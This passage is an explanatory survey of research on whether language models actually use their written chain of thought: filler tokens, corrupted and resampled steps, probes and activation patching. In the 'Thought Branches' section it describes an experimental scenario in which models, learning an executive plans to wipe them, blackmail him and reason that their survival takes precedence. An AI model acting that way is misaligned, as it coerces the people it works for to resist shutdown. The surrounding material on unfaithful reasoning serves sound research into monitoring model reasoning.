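To find out why, Sprague and colleagues separated planning from execution. In one problem, Courtney says that 48 people were present, and Kelly says this overstates the number by 20%. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and carrying it out gives 40. The models first wrote a plan as a short computer program. They then gave the answer at once, worked through the program in writing, or passed it to software to run. For many models and tasks, having a plan accounted for less than half of the improvement. Working through the program in writing brought most of the rest, and having software run it usually did better still. So these models mainly needed the steps to carry out calculations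 and keep track of the results.

These models wrote short chains of thought on request, so the results don't rule out that the longer searches reasoning models write would help with questions that have no equations.

### Reasoning models that skip their reasoning

A reasoning model writes its chain of thought between two markers and then gives a solution. In *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, Ma, He and colleagues (2025) replaced the chain of thought with the sentence "Okay, I think I have finished thinking." Their main model was DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which had learned to reason from text written by the larger DeepSeek-R1. After the inserted sentence, the model went straight to its solution and used between a fifth and a half of the usual number of tokens.

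On two sets of formal proofs, the model did about as well as with its full reasoning. On most of the other mathematics and programming tests, it did worse with one attempt at each problem but caught up when it had many. Ma and colleagues counted a problem as solved if any of $k$ attempts was correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$, the chance of this is

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

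A model that is right 20% of the time would solve 97% of such problems with 16 attempts at each. The higher rate is useful for formal proofs, where software can pick out the correct attempt, but it is weak evidence of how well the model reasons in any one attempt.

Ma and colleagues also compared the two methods at an equal length of 700 tokens. On problems from an American school competition, the model scored 51.3% when it skipped its reasoning and 28.9% when it reasoned. The lower score partly reflects unfinished reasoning, because the researchers cut the model off at that limit and made it answer.

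More importantly, the model still wrote out its solution step by step. The experiment removed only the long search, with its false starts and checks. It shows that much of a long chain of thought can be unnecessary, but not that the model can solve these problems without writing steps. *AdaptThink* (2025) reports a similar experiment on 500 competition problems sorted by difficulty, in which long reasoning helped notably only on the hard ones.

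Telling a model to skip its reasoning is a less reliable way to remove the written steps. According to the survey *Towards Concise and Adaptive Thinking in Large Reasoning Models* (2025), reasoning models often keep reasoning even when told to answer directly. A researcher who doesn't check the output may wrongly conclude that the model answered without writing any steps.

### Answers with no steps at all

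In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) had models answer with only the final number. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model from late 2025, solved 45% of 907 fairly easy competition problems this way, and 90.6% when it could reason first. So it didn't need written steps for about half of the problems it could solve. With the problem repeated five times in the prompt, it immediately answered how many ways there are to handcuff an octopus's eight tentacles in pairs (105), but it couldn't answer how many three-digit palindromes are multiples of 11 (eight).

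Greenblatt had to assemble a new set of problems because Opus 4.5 seemed to have memorized the well-known ones. Without reasoning, it scored 80–90% on the well-known problems and did no worse on the hard ones than on the easy ones, though it should have done worse on the hard ones if it had been solving them. A test on those problems alone would have made written steps look almost useless.

In Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, thirteen models had to multiply two four-digit numbers without reasoning first. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 got 98.5% right, whereas its predecessor GPT-5.2 got 33.2%. Baherwani and colleagues chose four digits because most models could already multiply three-digit numbers without steps, while five-digit numbers were too hard. That limit can be expected to move, since multiplication is a task that shallow circuits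 can do. (Even here, a model usually needs several forward passes, because it writes a seven- or eight-digit answer as more than one token.)

### From useless dots to useful ones

Filler tokens are tokens, such as dots, that carry no information about the problem. In 2023, Lanham and colleagues replaced a Claude model's chain of thought with dots and found no benefit over answering directly. Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, found the same for GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and Claude 2, using filler such as "a b c d e".

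These failures left it unclear whether transformers can't use filler or just hadn't learned to. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained tiny four-layer models on a task where filler ought to help. The input is a list of short strings of digits, and the model has to say whether it contains three strings whose digits add up to a number ending in 0 in every position. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three strings do, because 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10.

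The possible combinations can be checked in parallel. A list of $n$ items contains $n(n-1)/2$ pairs, or 66 for 12 items. Each dot can be used to add up one pair and, in the next layer, to check whether some third item completes the sum. The pass that writes the answer then only has to detect whether any of these checks succeeded. The models reached 100% accuracy with dots. On longer lists, they did much worse without dots, even after five times as much training.

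But the models learned to use the dots only because the training data also included examples with the sums of the pairs written out. When the written examples instead used steps that depended on earlier results, the models didn't learn to use the dots. Since people usually write reasoning of that kind, Pfau and colleagues thought the large models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler, but they left open whether larger ones might.

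Greenblatt found measurable gains from filler or repeated problems in models as old as Claude 3 Opus, which came out a month before Pfau and colleagues' paper. Counting from 1 to 300 before answering raised Opus 4.5's accuracy on the competition problems from 45% to 51%. Strings of dots and lorem ipsum placeholder text worked about as well. On generated arithmetic, counting to 100 raised the same model's accuracy from 46.8% to 58.7%. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not improve. Nobody is known to have trained Opus 4.5 to use filler, and Greenblatt suggests that the ability appears as models become more capable.

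In a 2026 post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt reported that filler also greatly improved the most capable models' answers to questions that combine several facts. Google's Gemini 3 Pro went from 18% to 34% correct on questions with three links.

The format of the extra tokens matters a lot, even for the same model. On Greenblatt's arithmetic problems, counting to 100 lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score from 53.2% to 31.8%, but repeating the problem ten times raised it to 68.3%. The model could therefore use extra tokens, and its lower score with counting doesn't show that it lacked that ability. The format may also explain the early failures with dots.

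Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025), in *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, found that filler helped much smaller models, which doesn't fit well with the idea that only capable models can use it. The largest gain, 12.4 points, was in a model with 1.7 billion parameters. Jang and colleagues think filler makes up for the model's small size. But the tests were multiple-choice questions without solved examples, so the filler may instead have made it easier for the model to answer in the right format. With more than 1,024 filler tokens, accuracy fell to between 20% and 30% in almost every case, about what guessing among four options would give.

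### What the dots contain

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, looked inside two large Chinese models with downloadable weights, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2. Neither had gone through the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. Brauer and colleagues gave them four kinds of questions:

- One fact plus a number: how old was Mozart when he died, plus 93? (35 + 93 = 128)
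- Two facts: what is the atomic number of tungsten plus that of carbon? (74 + 6 = 80)
- A letter: what is the last letter of the capital of the Indian state of Haryana? (Chandigarh, so "h")
- A system of equations: several made-up variables have values, and one depends on another.

In one example of the last kind, *bec* is 50, *cad* is twice *bec* minus 21, and the model has to work out twice *cad* minus 29. The calculation is

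$$50 \to 100 \to 79 \to 158 \to 129.$$

The other variables are distractions. This task requires no knowledge of facts, so everything between question and answer has to be computed.

The models had to answer without writing out any steps, either straight after the question or after filler such as dots or counting. Kimi K2 got an easier version of the equations because it did so badly on the original.

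| Task | DeepSeek V3, without → with filler | Kimi K2, without → with filler |
|---|---|---|
| One fact plus a number | 54% → 72% | – |
| Two facts | 21% → 24% | 27% → 36% |
| Letter | 61% → 70% | 69% → 75% |
| System of equations | 31% → 61% | 18% → 36% |

Filler placed before the question didn't help. Scrambled filler did worse than dots or ordinary counting on the one-fact task. Brauer and colleagues also tested a reasoning model, Kimi K2.5, with its reasoning switched off. When told not to reason in words, the model wrote its own filler in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, its accuracy on the equations rose from 28.7% to 39.2% with 25 dots and to 45.8% with counting.

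Brauer and colleagues used the logit lens to see what the models did during the filler. This technique treats an earlier layer's activations as if they came from the last layer, to show what tokens they would make most likely. In the two-fact task, the first atomic number appeared in the first few dots and the second in later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers just before the answer. When DeepSeek V3 got the answer wrong, the two atomic numbers were usually there but the sum was missing, so it had usually retrieved the facts but failed to add them.

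These readings required knowing which numbers to look for, so Brauer and colleagues also built a procedure that ranks the tokens that score highest at the dots without using the correct values. Across the four tasks, the hidden values were among the top two in 35–85% of cases. This rose to 82–94% when another language model interpreted a list of the top 50. Some of that increase came from clues in the list, such as the names of elements, which the interpreting model could use to choose among the numbers. The equations offered no such clues, and the middle value (79 in the example) was among DeepSeek V3's top two numbers in 82% of cases with or without the interpreter.

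A value that researchers can read from the activations may still have no effect on the answer. To test for an effect, Brauer and colleagues ran DeepSeek V3 on pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, such as Mozart's age at death plus 93 and the atomic number of silicon plus 93. They copied the activations at the dots from the first run into the second and changed nothing else. With 100 dots, the first question's answer rose from 96th to 11th place among the candidates for the next token in the second run, and the model gave that answer in 13% of cases.

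The same transplant worked with the equations, raising the other question's answer from 236th place to 15th, though the model gave that answer in only 6.4% of cases. More often, the transplant made the model's answer wrong. In the two-fact task, copying just the 12 positions where the first atomic number was readable produced 93% of the effect of copying all 53, while copying the other 41 had very little effect.

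This is strong evidence that the model's answer depends partly on what it computes at the dots. The dots are the same for every question, so the content that matters is in the activations and not in the text.

Computation without written steps also differs from a written derivation. Brauer and colleagues compared DeepSeek V3 solving the equations with no filler, with dots and with written steps, using 500 runs of each. With neither dots nor written steps, the values formed one after another from lower to higher layers, at the position just before the answer. With dots, they formed in the same order through the layers, but across many positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it down.

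So the dots seem to spread the usual single-pass computation over more columns without making it any longer, as expected from the theorems on blank tokens. The computation for the example's five numbers evidently fits into DeepSeek V3's roughly 60 layers. A much longer chain of equations might not fit, and in that case dots should help less than written steps. The comparison is only visual and covers a single task, and Brauer and colleagues don't claim it proves that the two methods are different algorithms.

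### Gains that have another source

Baherwani and colleagues tested filler on more models and with 17 kinds of tokens, including Fibonacci numbers, animal names and US states. They found gains of up to 13 percentage points. The table shows results for some of the models when they counted from 1 to 100 before answering arithmetic problems with five to seven nested operations.

| Model | Arithmetic, without → with filler | Multiplication, without → with filler |
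|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% → 57.0% | 71.8% → 81.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% → 61.7% | 96.0% → 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% → 32.7% | 70.6% → 77.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 23.2% → 26.2% | 33.2% → 30.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% → 9.7% | 69.6% → 69.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 gained 30 points on arithmetic when asked to write filler, but this figure isn't reliable because it wrote out its reasoning in about 90% of its answers. Baherwani and colleagues discarded those answers, and the rest were probably to easier problems. They could measure the effect of this in Opus 4.5, because its maker let users write the beginning of its reply. Opus 4.5 scored 67.4% on the answers that weren't discarded when it wrote its own filler, and 57.0% when the researchers supplied both the filler and the word "Answer:" so that it couldn't reason in between.

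The choice of filler tokens affected the results, which suggests that filler does more than give a model extra room to compute. For Qwen3-235B, the kinds of filler that did the most harm without solved examples helped the most with five or ten. In the larger Qwen3.5-397B, animal names cut the multiplication score from 90.6% to nearly zero because the model wrote long texts instead of short answers. It could still multiply, so the low score isn't evidence about whether multiplication needs written steps.

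The result hardest to reconcile with the idea that filler gives a model working room came from Qwen3-235B. Without solved examples, it got 57.3% of the multiplications right, and counting raised this to 60.9%. Baherwani and colleagues then blocked the filler from attending to anything before it, including the question, and the score was still 60.7%. The model couldn't have used the filler to work on the question, because no information about the question reached it. They suggest that the filler may have changed where the model directs its attention, or helped by moving the answer to a later position. A correct answer after filler therefore doesn't by itself show that the model used the filler to compute something.

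The gain in that experiment was small, and other models' gains may have a different source. Opus 4.5 scored 71.8% on multiplication with no filler, 73.4% with the word "pause" repeated many times before the question, and 80.7% with it repeated after the question. If the repeated word had only prompted the model to take more care, it should have worked about as well in either place. The transplants give more direct evidence for DeepSeek V3. Copying the activations at the dots from one question to another had an effect, so the activations must have differed between questions.

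## Experiments that change what the written steps say

Experimenters test whether a model uses the steps it writes by changing their content. If the model works from those steps, a different step should lead to a different answer. Removing the steps shows only whether the model can do without them.

Lanham and colleagues established this method in 2023. One of their questions is about an imaginary people, the Huhulians. Of all Huhulians, 30% own at least one TV, and 24% of those owners have at least four. What percentage of Huhulians own at least four? The model multiplied 0.24 by 0.3 and correctly chose 7.2% from five options. The experimenters then swapped in a sentence with 20% instead of 24%, left the question as it was, and let the model continue. In outline, the new chain of thought was:

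> 30% own at least one TV.
>
> 20% of those own four or more. (altered)
>
> 20% of 30% is 6%.
>
> Answer: 4.67%

The mistake affected the answer, and because 6% wasn't an option, the model chose another wrong figure. If it had still answered 7.2%, the model might not have used the step, or it might have corrected the mistake by going back to the 24% in the question. The altered line in 17 × 24 left the same two possibilities, but there are also two other possible explanations here.

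- The answer was also available by another route. The model normally uses the step, but it can also multiply the two numbers in the question directly, or remember a similar problem.
- The options hid the effect. Lanham and colleagues noticed that the model often chose the option nearest to its result. The nearest option to 6% is 7.2%, so a model that followed the mistake completely could still have ended up with the right answer.

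Only an idle step plays no part in reaching the answer, so an unchanged answer is weak evidence that the model ignores its reasoning.

### Cutting, corrupting and rewording

Lanham and colleagues ran most of their tests on an assistant model with 175 billion parameters, using eight sets of multiple-choice questions. The model's chains of thought averaged four sentences. In the truncation test, they cut the chain after each sentence in turn and made the model answer immediately. In the mistake test, another model rewrote one sentence to include an error, as in the TV example, and the original model wrote the rest of the chain.

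The table shows results for five of the eight sets. The two middle columns give roughly the share of answers that changed, averaged over every possible position of the cut or mistake.

| Questions | Changed by cutting | Changed by a mistake | Accuracy gained from the full chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 44% | 52% | 15.3 points |
| Logic (LogiQA) | 26% | 31% | 1.0 |
| Exams (MMLU) | 12% | 21% | 3.8 |
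| Completing a text (HellaSwag) | 12% | 23% | −4.7 |
| Easy school science (ARC Easy) | 2% | 7% | 0.8 |

The model's answers depended heavily on its written steps for algebra problems and hardly at all for easy science questions. For logic problems, the steps often changed the answer but barely improved accuracy, so comparing only the scores with and without steps would have missed their influence.

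In the paraphrase test, another model reworded the beginning of the chain without seeing the question, and the original model continued from there. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the model probably wasn't encoding useful information in its choice of words or punctuation. But a paraphrase normally keeps the numbers, so this test wouldn't detect a code in the numbers themselves, such as the Catalan numbers stored ten too high.

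Lanham and colleagues also compared models of different sizes by checking how often each gave the same answer with and without a chain of thought. On seven of the eight question sets, a model with 13 billion parameters changed its answer more often than one with 175 billion. Models with fewer than 13 billion gained little or nothing from writing steps. When models added two to sixteen numbers, the steps also made less difference for larger models and easier sums. So how much a model relies on its steps depends on how hard the task is for that model. However, this comparison can't distinguish a model that ignores its steps from a capable one that uses them but could do without them.

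### Why a changed answer doesn't prove that the step was needed

A wrong step can mislead a model that would have answered correctly without any steps. To show that the model needed the step, researchers would also have to remove it and see the model fail.

The model may also be copying an answer instead of following the reasoning. Garcia (2026), in *The Last Word Often Wins*, gave small models worked solutions to GSM8K problems, each ending with a sentence that stated the answer. For Qwen 2.5-3B, corrupting the last third of the solution cut accuracy from 97% to 21%, while corrupting the first or middle third did no damage. When Garcia removed the answer sentence and kept all the reasoning, corrupting the last third lowered accuracy by only four points, which suggests that the large drop depended mainly on the answer sentence rather than the late reasoning steps.

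Garcia then paired correct or corrupted reasoning with a correct or wrong answer sentence. The table shows how often the same model gave the correct answer.

| | Correct answer sentence | Wrong answer sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | 100% | 40% |
| Corrupted reasoning | 95% | 2% |

The answer sentence mattered most, but the reasoning also had an effect. When the answer sentence was wrong, correct reasoning raised accuracy from 2% to 40%. Larger models were much harder to mislead, and Qwen 2.5-32B followed the wrong sentence only 1% of the time. These results show that a corruption test can be misleading if the experimenter doesn't check where the answer appears. Garcia's models were reading finished solutions, though, so the experiment doesn't show how a model uses its steps as it writes them.

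This is relevant to a claim that later steps matter less. Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, corrupted one step, cut everything after it, and measured how far the model still preferred the correct answer to the strongest wrong one. If $D$ is the size of that preference, the effect of the corruption is

$$\frac{D_{\text{original}} - D_{\text{corrupted}}}{|D_{\text{original}}|} \times 100.$$

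They tested three models with about seven to nine billion parameters on matching brackets, logic puzzles with made-up words, and GSM8K. They report that the effect peaks 70–85% of the way through the chain, and that later steps contribute little or do harm.

The peaks they list are more scattered than that. On GSM8K, they fall at step 5 or 6 of 8, but on the logic puzzles, two of the three models peak at the last of 16 steps. Cutting the chain also leaves the corrupted step right before the answer, so a late peak may only mark the step that contains the result. Ye and colleagues acknowledge that corrupting a step may have little effect because the earlier steps were already enough to reach the answer.

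One of their models, Gemma 2 9B, got 99% of the logic puzzles right, and corrupting its steps strengthened its preference for the correct answer by about half on average. Ye and colleagues conclude that the model didn't rely on its steps and that they hindered it. A simpler explanation may be that the answer is always true or false, and a corrupted step such as "No wumpus is a zumpus" might push the model towards "false" when that is correct. On GSM8K, corruption weakened the same model's preference by 61.5%, so its steps did influence its answers there.

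### Resampling one sentence at a time

A mistake that an experimenter inserts into a model's reasoning may be one the model would never write. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, avoided this problem by having the model write replacements for its own sentences. They used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model and ten hard competition problems that the model solved 25% to 75% of the time. For each problem, they took one correct and one incorrect chain of thought, averaging 144 sentences.

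For each sentence $S_i$, they had the model finish the problem 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times from just before it, so that the model wrote a new sentence $T_i$ instead. They kept the cases where the new sentence had a different meaning, and defined

$$\text{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\ \big\|\ p(A)\,\big].$$

Here $p(A)$ describes how often each answer occurred when the original sentence was used, and $p(A')$ describes how often each occurred when a different sentence was used. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is a standard measure of how much two distributions differ, and is zero when they are the same.

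Sentences that set out a plan, or that expressed doubt and went back, had more effect on the answer than sentences that did calculations or recalled facts. In one problem, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits, while each of the other four 6s takes four. The model initially counted four for all five and got 20. In its thirteenth sentence, it decided to convert the number to decimal instead. It got 419,430, which lies between $2^{18}$ and $2^{19}$ and therefore has 19 binary digits. The chance of a correct answer rose sharply when the model decided to convert, before it had calculated anything by the new method.

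When Bogdan and colleagues instead cut the chain after each sentence and forced the model to answer, calculations had the largest effect. This is compatible with the resampling result. Once the chain includes a plan to convert the number, nearly every continuation does the conversion, so resampling one line of the calculation changes little. A line can therefore score low because it was bound to appear, even if the model needed it to reach the answer.

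In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) dealt with this by resampling repeatedly until the content of a sentence no longer came back. In their fictional scenario, a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive is about to wipe it and is having an affair. Some models respond by threatening to expose him. Their reasoning may include sentences such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations." These sentences disappeared after about one to four rounds of resampling, and removing them made almost no difference to how the model acted. Sentences in which the model planned the threat had more influence.

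Macar and colleagues also inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns. Sentences they wrote themselves or took from other chains of thought hardly changed how often the models resorted to blackmail. Similar sentences selected from the model's own continuations at that point had a much larger effect, and in some cases stopped the blackmail altogether. So a handwritten edit can make a step look less important than it is. In mathematics, however, handwritten sentences changed the model's course more often than resampled ones (65% of cases compared with 55%), so the size of this error depends on the task.

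### Deleting the evidence for a step

Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 medical exam questions. Each model gave up to five reasoning steps and supported each one with an exact quotation from the question. The researchers then blacked out one quoted passage at a time and asked the question again. This removed the evidence for a step but left the model free to write new reasoning, although the researchers describe it as removing reasoning steps.

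The answer changed in only 10–12% of cases. Afolabi and colleagues infer that the stated steps often don't drive the answer. But their own example suggests that the answer may stay the same because the remaining information is enough. A baby has recurrent bacterial infections, silver hair and large microbe-filled bubbles in certain white blood cells. With "recurrent bacterial infections" blacked out, the question still mentions the other two signs and says that he has been in hospital several times for bacterial infections. A doctor could use all three signs and still reach the same diagnosis without one of them.

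They also point out that deletions corrected 14–31% of wrong answers and spoiled 5–11% of right ones. But each model had only 8 to 14 wrong answers to correct, and average accuracy fell slightly for all three, so the study doesn't show that the models would do better without the evidence they cite.

### The same reasoning in more words

If the steps help because of their content, a model should do about as well with a short version as with a long one. To test this, Wang and Reid (2026), in *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, had 25 models solve the same problems many times. They paired short chains with longer ones that came from the same model, followed the same plan, and had at least 1.5 times as many tokens. Another model judged whether the plans matched.

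On 500 competition problems, the longer chains of 13 reasoning models were 0.5 percentage points less accurate on average than the shorter ones. For five models trained on text from DeepSeek-R1, the longer chains were 1.9 points more accurate. Where longer chains did better, the extra text more often contained checks, while restatement made no difference. An extra check changes a chain's content as well as its length, so this supports the view that content matters more than length.

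Wang and Reid also had models rewrite chains of thought in terse and wordy versions, then gave both to four models on eight sets of questions. In 25 of the 32 combinations of model and question set, the wordy version did better under at least one of the two methods they used to check that the versions matched. The gain was typically one to four points, but one model gained 27.6 points on a task about joining letters from several words, and another lost 20.6 on the coin task.

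In a stress test, they replaced every number in the chains with a placeholder, and the advantage of the wordy versions grew to a median of 3.24 times its original size. In a problem about 24 boxes of 17 pens, for instance, removing the numbers from "17 × 24 = 408" leaves only the fact that something is multiplied, while "Multiply the pens in each box by the number of boxes" is unaffected. The test shows that models can use a description of what to calculate, but it exaggerates how much the extra words help when the numbers are visible. Padding the terse version with fluent but irrelevant text didn't produce the same benefit.

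The abstract of *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?*, a paper for the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, describes a further test with quiz questions. When the reasoning named a person or thing, the model became far more likely to give that name as its answer, whether or not it was correct. The increase was 12 to 17 nats, which multiplies a tiny initial probability by more than 100,000. A step can therefore change an answer just by mentioning a name, without the model following any argument.

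### Training on traces from the wrong maze

All these experiments alter text written by a model that is already trained. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod, Stechly, Kambhampati and colleagues (2025) instead changed the text that models learn from. They trained models with half a billion parameters from scratch to find paths through mazes on a 30 × 30 grid.

Most of the training examples' intermediate text came from A\*, a standard search method. For each square $n$, A\* adds the number of moves from the start, $g(n)$, to an estimate of the distance to the goal,

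$$h(n) = |x_n - x_{\text{goal}}| + |y_n - y_{\text{goal}}|,$$

and explores the square with the lowest total next. If the search reaches square (3, 4) in 7 moves and the goal is at (10, 9), the estimate is 7 + 5 = 12 and the total is 19. The program records this as "create 3 4 c7 c12". A model trained on such records, or traces, writes a trace of its own and then a path, and a computer can check both.

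Models trained on correct traces found more paths than models trained on solutions alone, but they often wrote an invalid trace before a correct path. Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models on swapped traces, pairing each maze with the record of a search through a different maze. These models did about as well as those trained on correct traces, and better on kinds of maze that weren't in the training data. Trace length also had little to do with how hard a maze was to solve.

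A trace about another maze doesn't give the path through this one, so the traces must have helped in some other way. The models may have used the extra tokens for additional computation, as some models do with filler, or the traces may have helped them learn. In *Position* (2025), Kambhampati and colleagues suggest that the benefit may come from a consistent pattern in the training data rather than the meaning of the trace. They conclude that people should stop treating such text as a record of thinking. On this view, DeepSeek-R1 writing "aha" isn't evidence of a sudden insight.

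The maze experiments show that written steps can help even when their content is irrelevant, so an improvement in accuracy doesn't prove that a model uses the meaning of its steps. But small maze models may be poor guides to large language models. The models with swapped traces were trained only on traces that didn't match their mazes, so learning to use the content wouldn't have helped them solve the mazes. A large model is trained on vast amounts of human text, in which a figure like "24%" usually relates to the sentences around it. In the TV problem, changing one percentage changed the large model's calculation and its answer.

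Valmeekam and colleagues chose small models because nobody can formally check the long, ambiguous chains of thought that large ones write. They also trained their models further with reinforcement learning, which rewarded correct paths and ignored the traces. The models found more correct paths, but their traces didn't consistently become more valid and sometimes became less so. This result is less likely to be peculiar to mazes, because developers often train large reasoning models in the same way.

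## Measurements of when the answer forms inside the model

Most of the experiments so far changed the text and checked how the answer changed. Researchers with access to a model's activations can also look for the answer there before the model writes it. If the answer is already present before the first written step, that step can't have produced it, though later steps might still change it.

Researchers use three main methods to measure when the answer forms. The first uses a probe, a small classifier that learns to read information from activations. Researchers run the model on many questions, record its activations partway through the chain of thought, and train the probe to predict the answer the model will eventually give. If the probe also succeeds on new questions, the activations contain information about the answer. This evidence is correlational because, as Ye and colleagues note,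 a probe can find information that the model doesn't use.

To force an early answer, researchers cut off the chain of thought and make the model answer at once, as Lanham and colleagues did in 2023. This intervention on the text shows that the model can answer without the missing steps, but not that it had formed that answer before they asked for it.

In activation patching, researchers copy activations from one run of a model into another, as Brauer and colleagues did with the dots. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a variant of this on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model that correctly answers "Austin" when asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. When they suppressed the activity representing Texas and added the activity that represented California in a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".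 Its answer therefore depended on an intermediate step, the state, that it never wrote down. Patching gives causal evidence, but it can also produce patterns of activity that would never occur in the model by itself.

### Easy and hard questions

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, studied two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 with 671 billion parameters and OpenAI's GPT-OSS with 120 billion. The models answered four-option questions from MMLU, which mostly require recall, and from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. At many points in each chain of thought, Boppana and colleagues tried to predict the model's final answer in three ways:

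- A probe combined the activations from all the tokens so far.
- A forced early answer made the model choose a letter immediately.
- A monitor, which was another language model, read the text so far and named the answer it was leaning towards, or none if there was no sign of one.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, and the monitor matched their accuracy only later. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning text performative, because the model keeps deliberating in writing after it has become confident of its answer. On GPQA, all three methods started with much lower accuracy and improved gradually.

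To measure the difference, they compared how steeply each method's accuracy rose over the chain. Suppose the probe's accuracy rises steadily from 80% to 95%, and the monitor's from 40% to 95%. The slopes are 0.15 and 0.55, so the gap is 0.40. These are the gaps they found:

| Model and questions | Probe and monitor | Forced answer and monitor |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
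| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

A gap near zero means the two methods improved at the same rate, not that they were equally accurate. A probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout would also have a gap of zero. So R1's gap of 0.012 on hard questions is good evidence that its answers formed while it was writing, but not that the text revealed each answer right away. GPT-OSS had a considerable gap even on the hard questions.

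A probe might also compute the answers itself instead of reading them from the model. To check this, Boppana and colleagues trained a probe on random labels, and it did no better than chance. This does little to rule out the possibility, because no probe could learn from random labels how to predict the answers to new questions. The forced answers are more convincing, since they show the same contrast between easy and hard questions without a probe.

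The answer also became readable earlier in larger models. Boppana and colleagues tested four smaller models trained to reason using text from R1. On MMLU, the probe for the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters) started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain. Averaged over the whole chain, probe accuracy was 55% for this model, 73% for the 32-billion-parameter model and 88% for R1. Accuracy probably rose with size because larger models can answer more of the questions without written steps. Lanham and colleagues similarly found that more capable models depend less on written steps for the same task.

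### Second thoughts and early stopping

Reasoning models often write that they have just realized something, or go back and correct themselves. These changes of course were less common when the model was already confident, which suggests they are not only for show. In 215 of R1's 522 MMLU responses, the probe's confidence in the final answer was at least 90% throughout. These responses contained 2.0 changes of course per hundred steps, compared with 4.5 in the others. For GPT-OSS, the figures were 5.3 and 9.6.

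The counts in *Reasoning Theater* show that the models reconsider in writing about twice as often when they are less confident. They don't support the abstract's stronger claim that this happens "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. The reconsiderations also don't reliably coincide with the shifts. On MMLU, R1 was twice as likely to reconsider in the ten steps after a shift as at other times, but not on GPQA. In GPT-OSS, the written change tended to come before the shift. The results also varied with how many steps Boppana and colleagues counted as "after".

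Two of R1's responses show the difference between performative and useful text. The first was to a question about what people meant by the term "New World Order". The probe predicted the answer with more than 90% confidence from the start, yet R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. The second was to a question about what a line of code prints in Python 3. R1 first reasoned as if the code were in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in the Python 2 answer rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 considered how Python 3 differs, and both the text and the probe switched to another answer. So later text can correct a guess even after a probe reads it with 90% confidence.

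If such corrections are rare, a system could save time by stopping once the probe is confident. Boppana and colleagues report savings of up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU and 30% on GPQA with similar accuracy. In a more detailed comparison, stopping R1 at 95% confidence on MMLU saved 68% of the tokens and kept 97% of its performance. On GPQA, stopping at 80% confidence saved 50% of the tokens and also kept 97% of its performance. Most of the text on MMLU evidently didn't change the answer, but neither does a check that confirms it, and the model can't determine in advance which of its answers a check would correct.

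### What a probe may be picking up

Multiple-choice questions make it easier to read an answer early. Suppose a model is asked whether 17 × 24 is 308, 408, 508 or 608. A rough estimate of 20 × 20 = 400 is enough to pick the right option, so a probe could find that option before the model has calculated the exact product. Without the options, the model would have to produce all three digits.

Newer tools don't require a list of possible answers. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method in which one copy of a model turns an activation into a short text and a second copy tries to reconstruct the activation from that text. Training improves the texts by rewarding accurate reconstruction. When Claude Opus 4.6 was writing a rhyming couplet, the texts mentioned the planned rhyme, "rabbit", before the model wrote it. Anthropic warns that the texts sometimes contain invented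 details, so by themselves they are weaker evidence than an intervention. Lindsey and colleagues had found similar planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku and tested it by suppressing "rabbit" and adding "green". The intervention affected the last word of the second line only when they made it at the line break before that line.

A probe may also detect what the model is about to write, whether or not that is its answer. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026), in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, tested this on puzzles with several candidate answers. They used responses in which Qwen3.5-4B, a small model, named a wrong candidate before ending up with the right answer. Just before the model named the wrong candidate, a probe identified that candidate 97% of the time. At the same point, a similar probe for the final answer was right only 22% of the time, close to the 19% expected by chance.

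But when Han and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on MMLU, the final answer was much easier to read than the next option, even before the model had mentioned any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe gave the model's answer 80% of the time and the correct answer only 12%, so the probe wasn't solving the questions itself. The task, model and type of probe all differed from the first experiment, and any of them could explain the different result. The MMLU experiment is closer to *Reasoning Theater* and supports its finding that the answer to such questions is often readable early.

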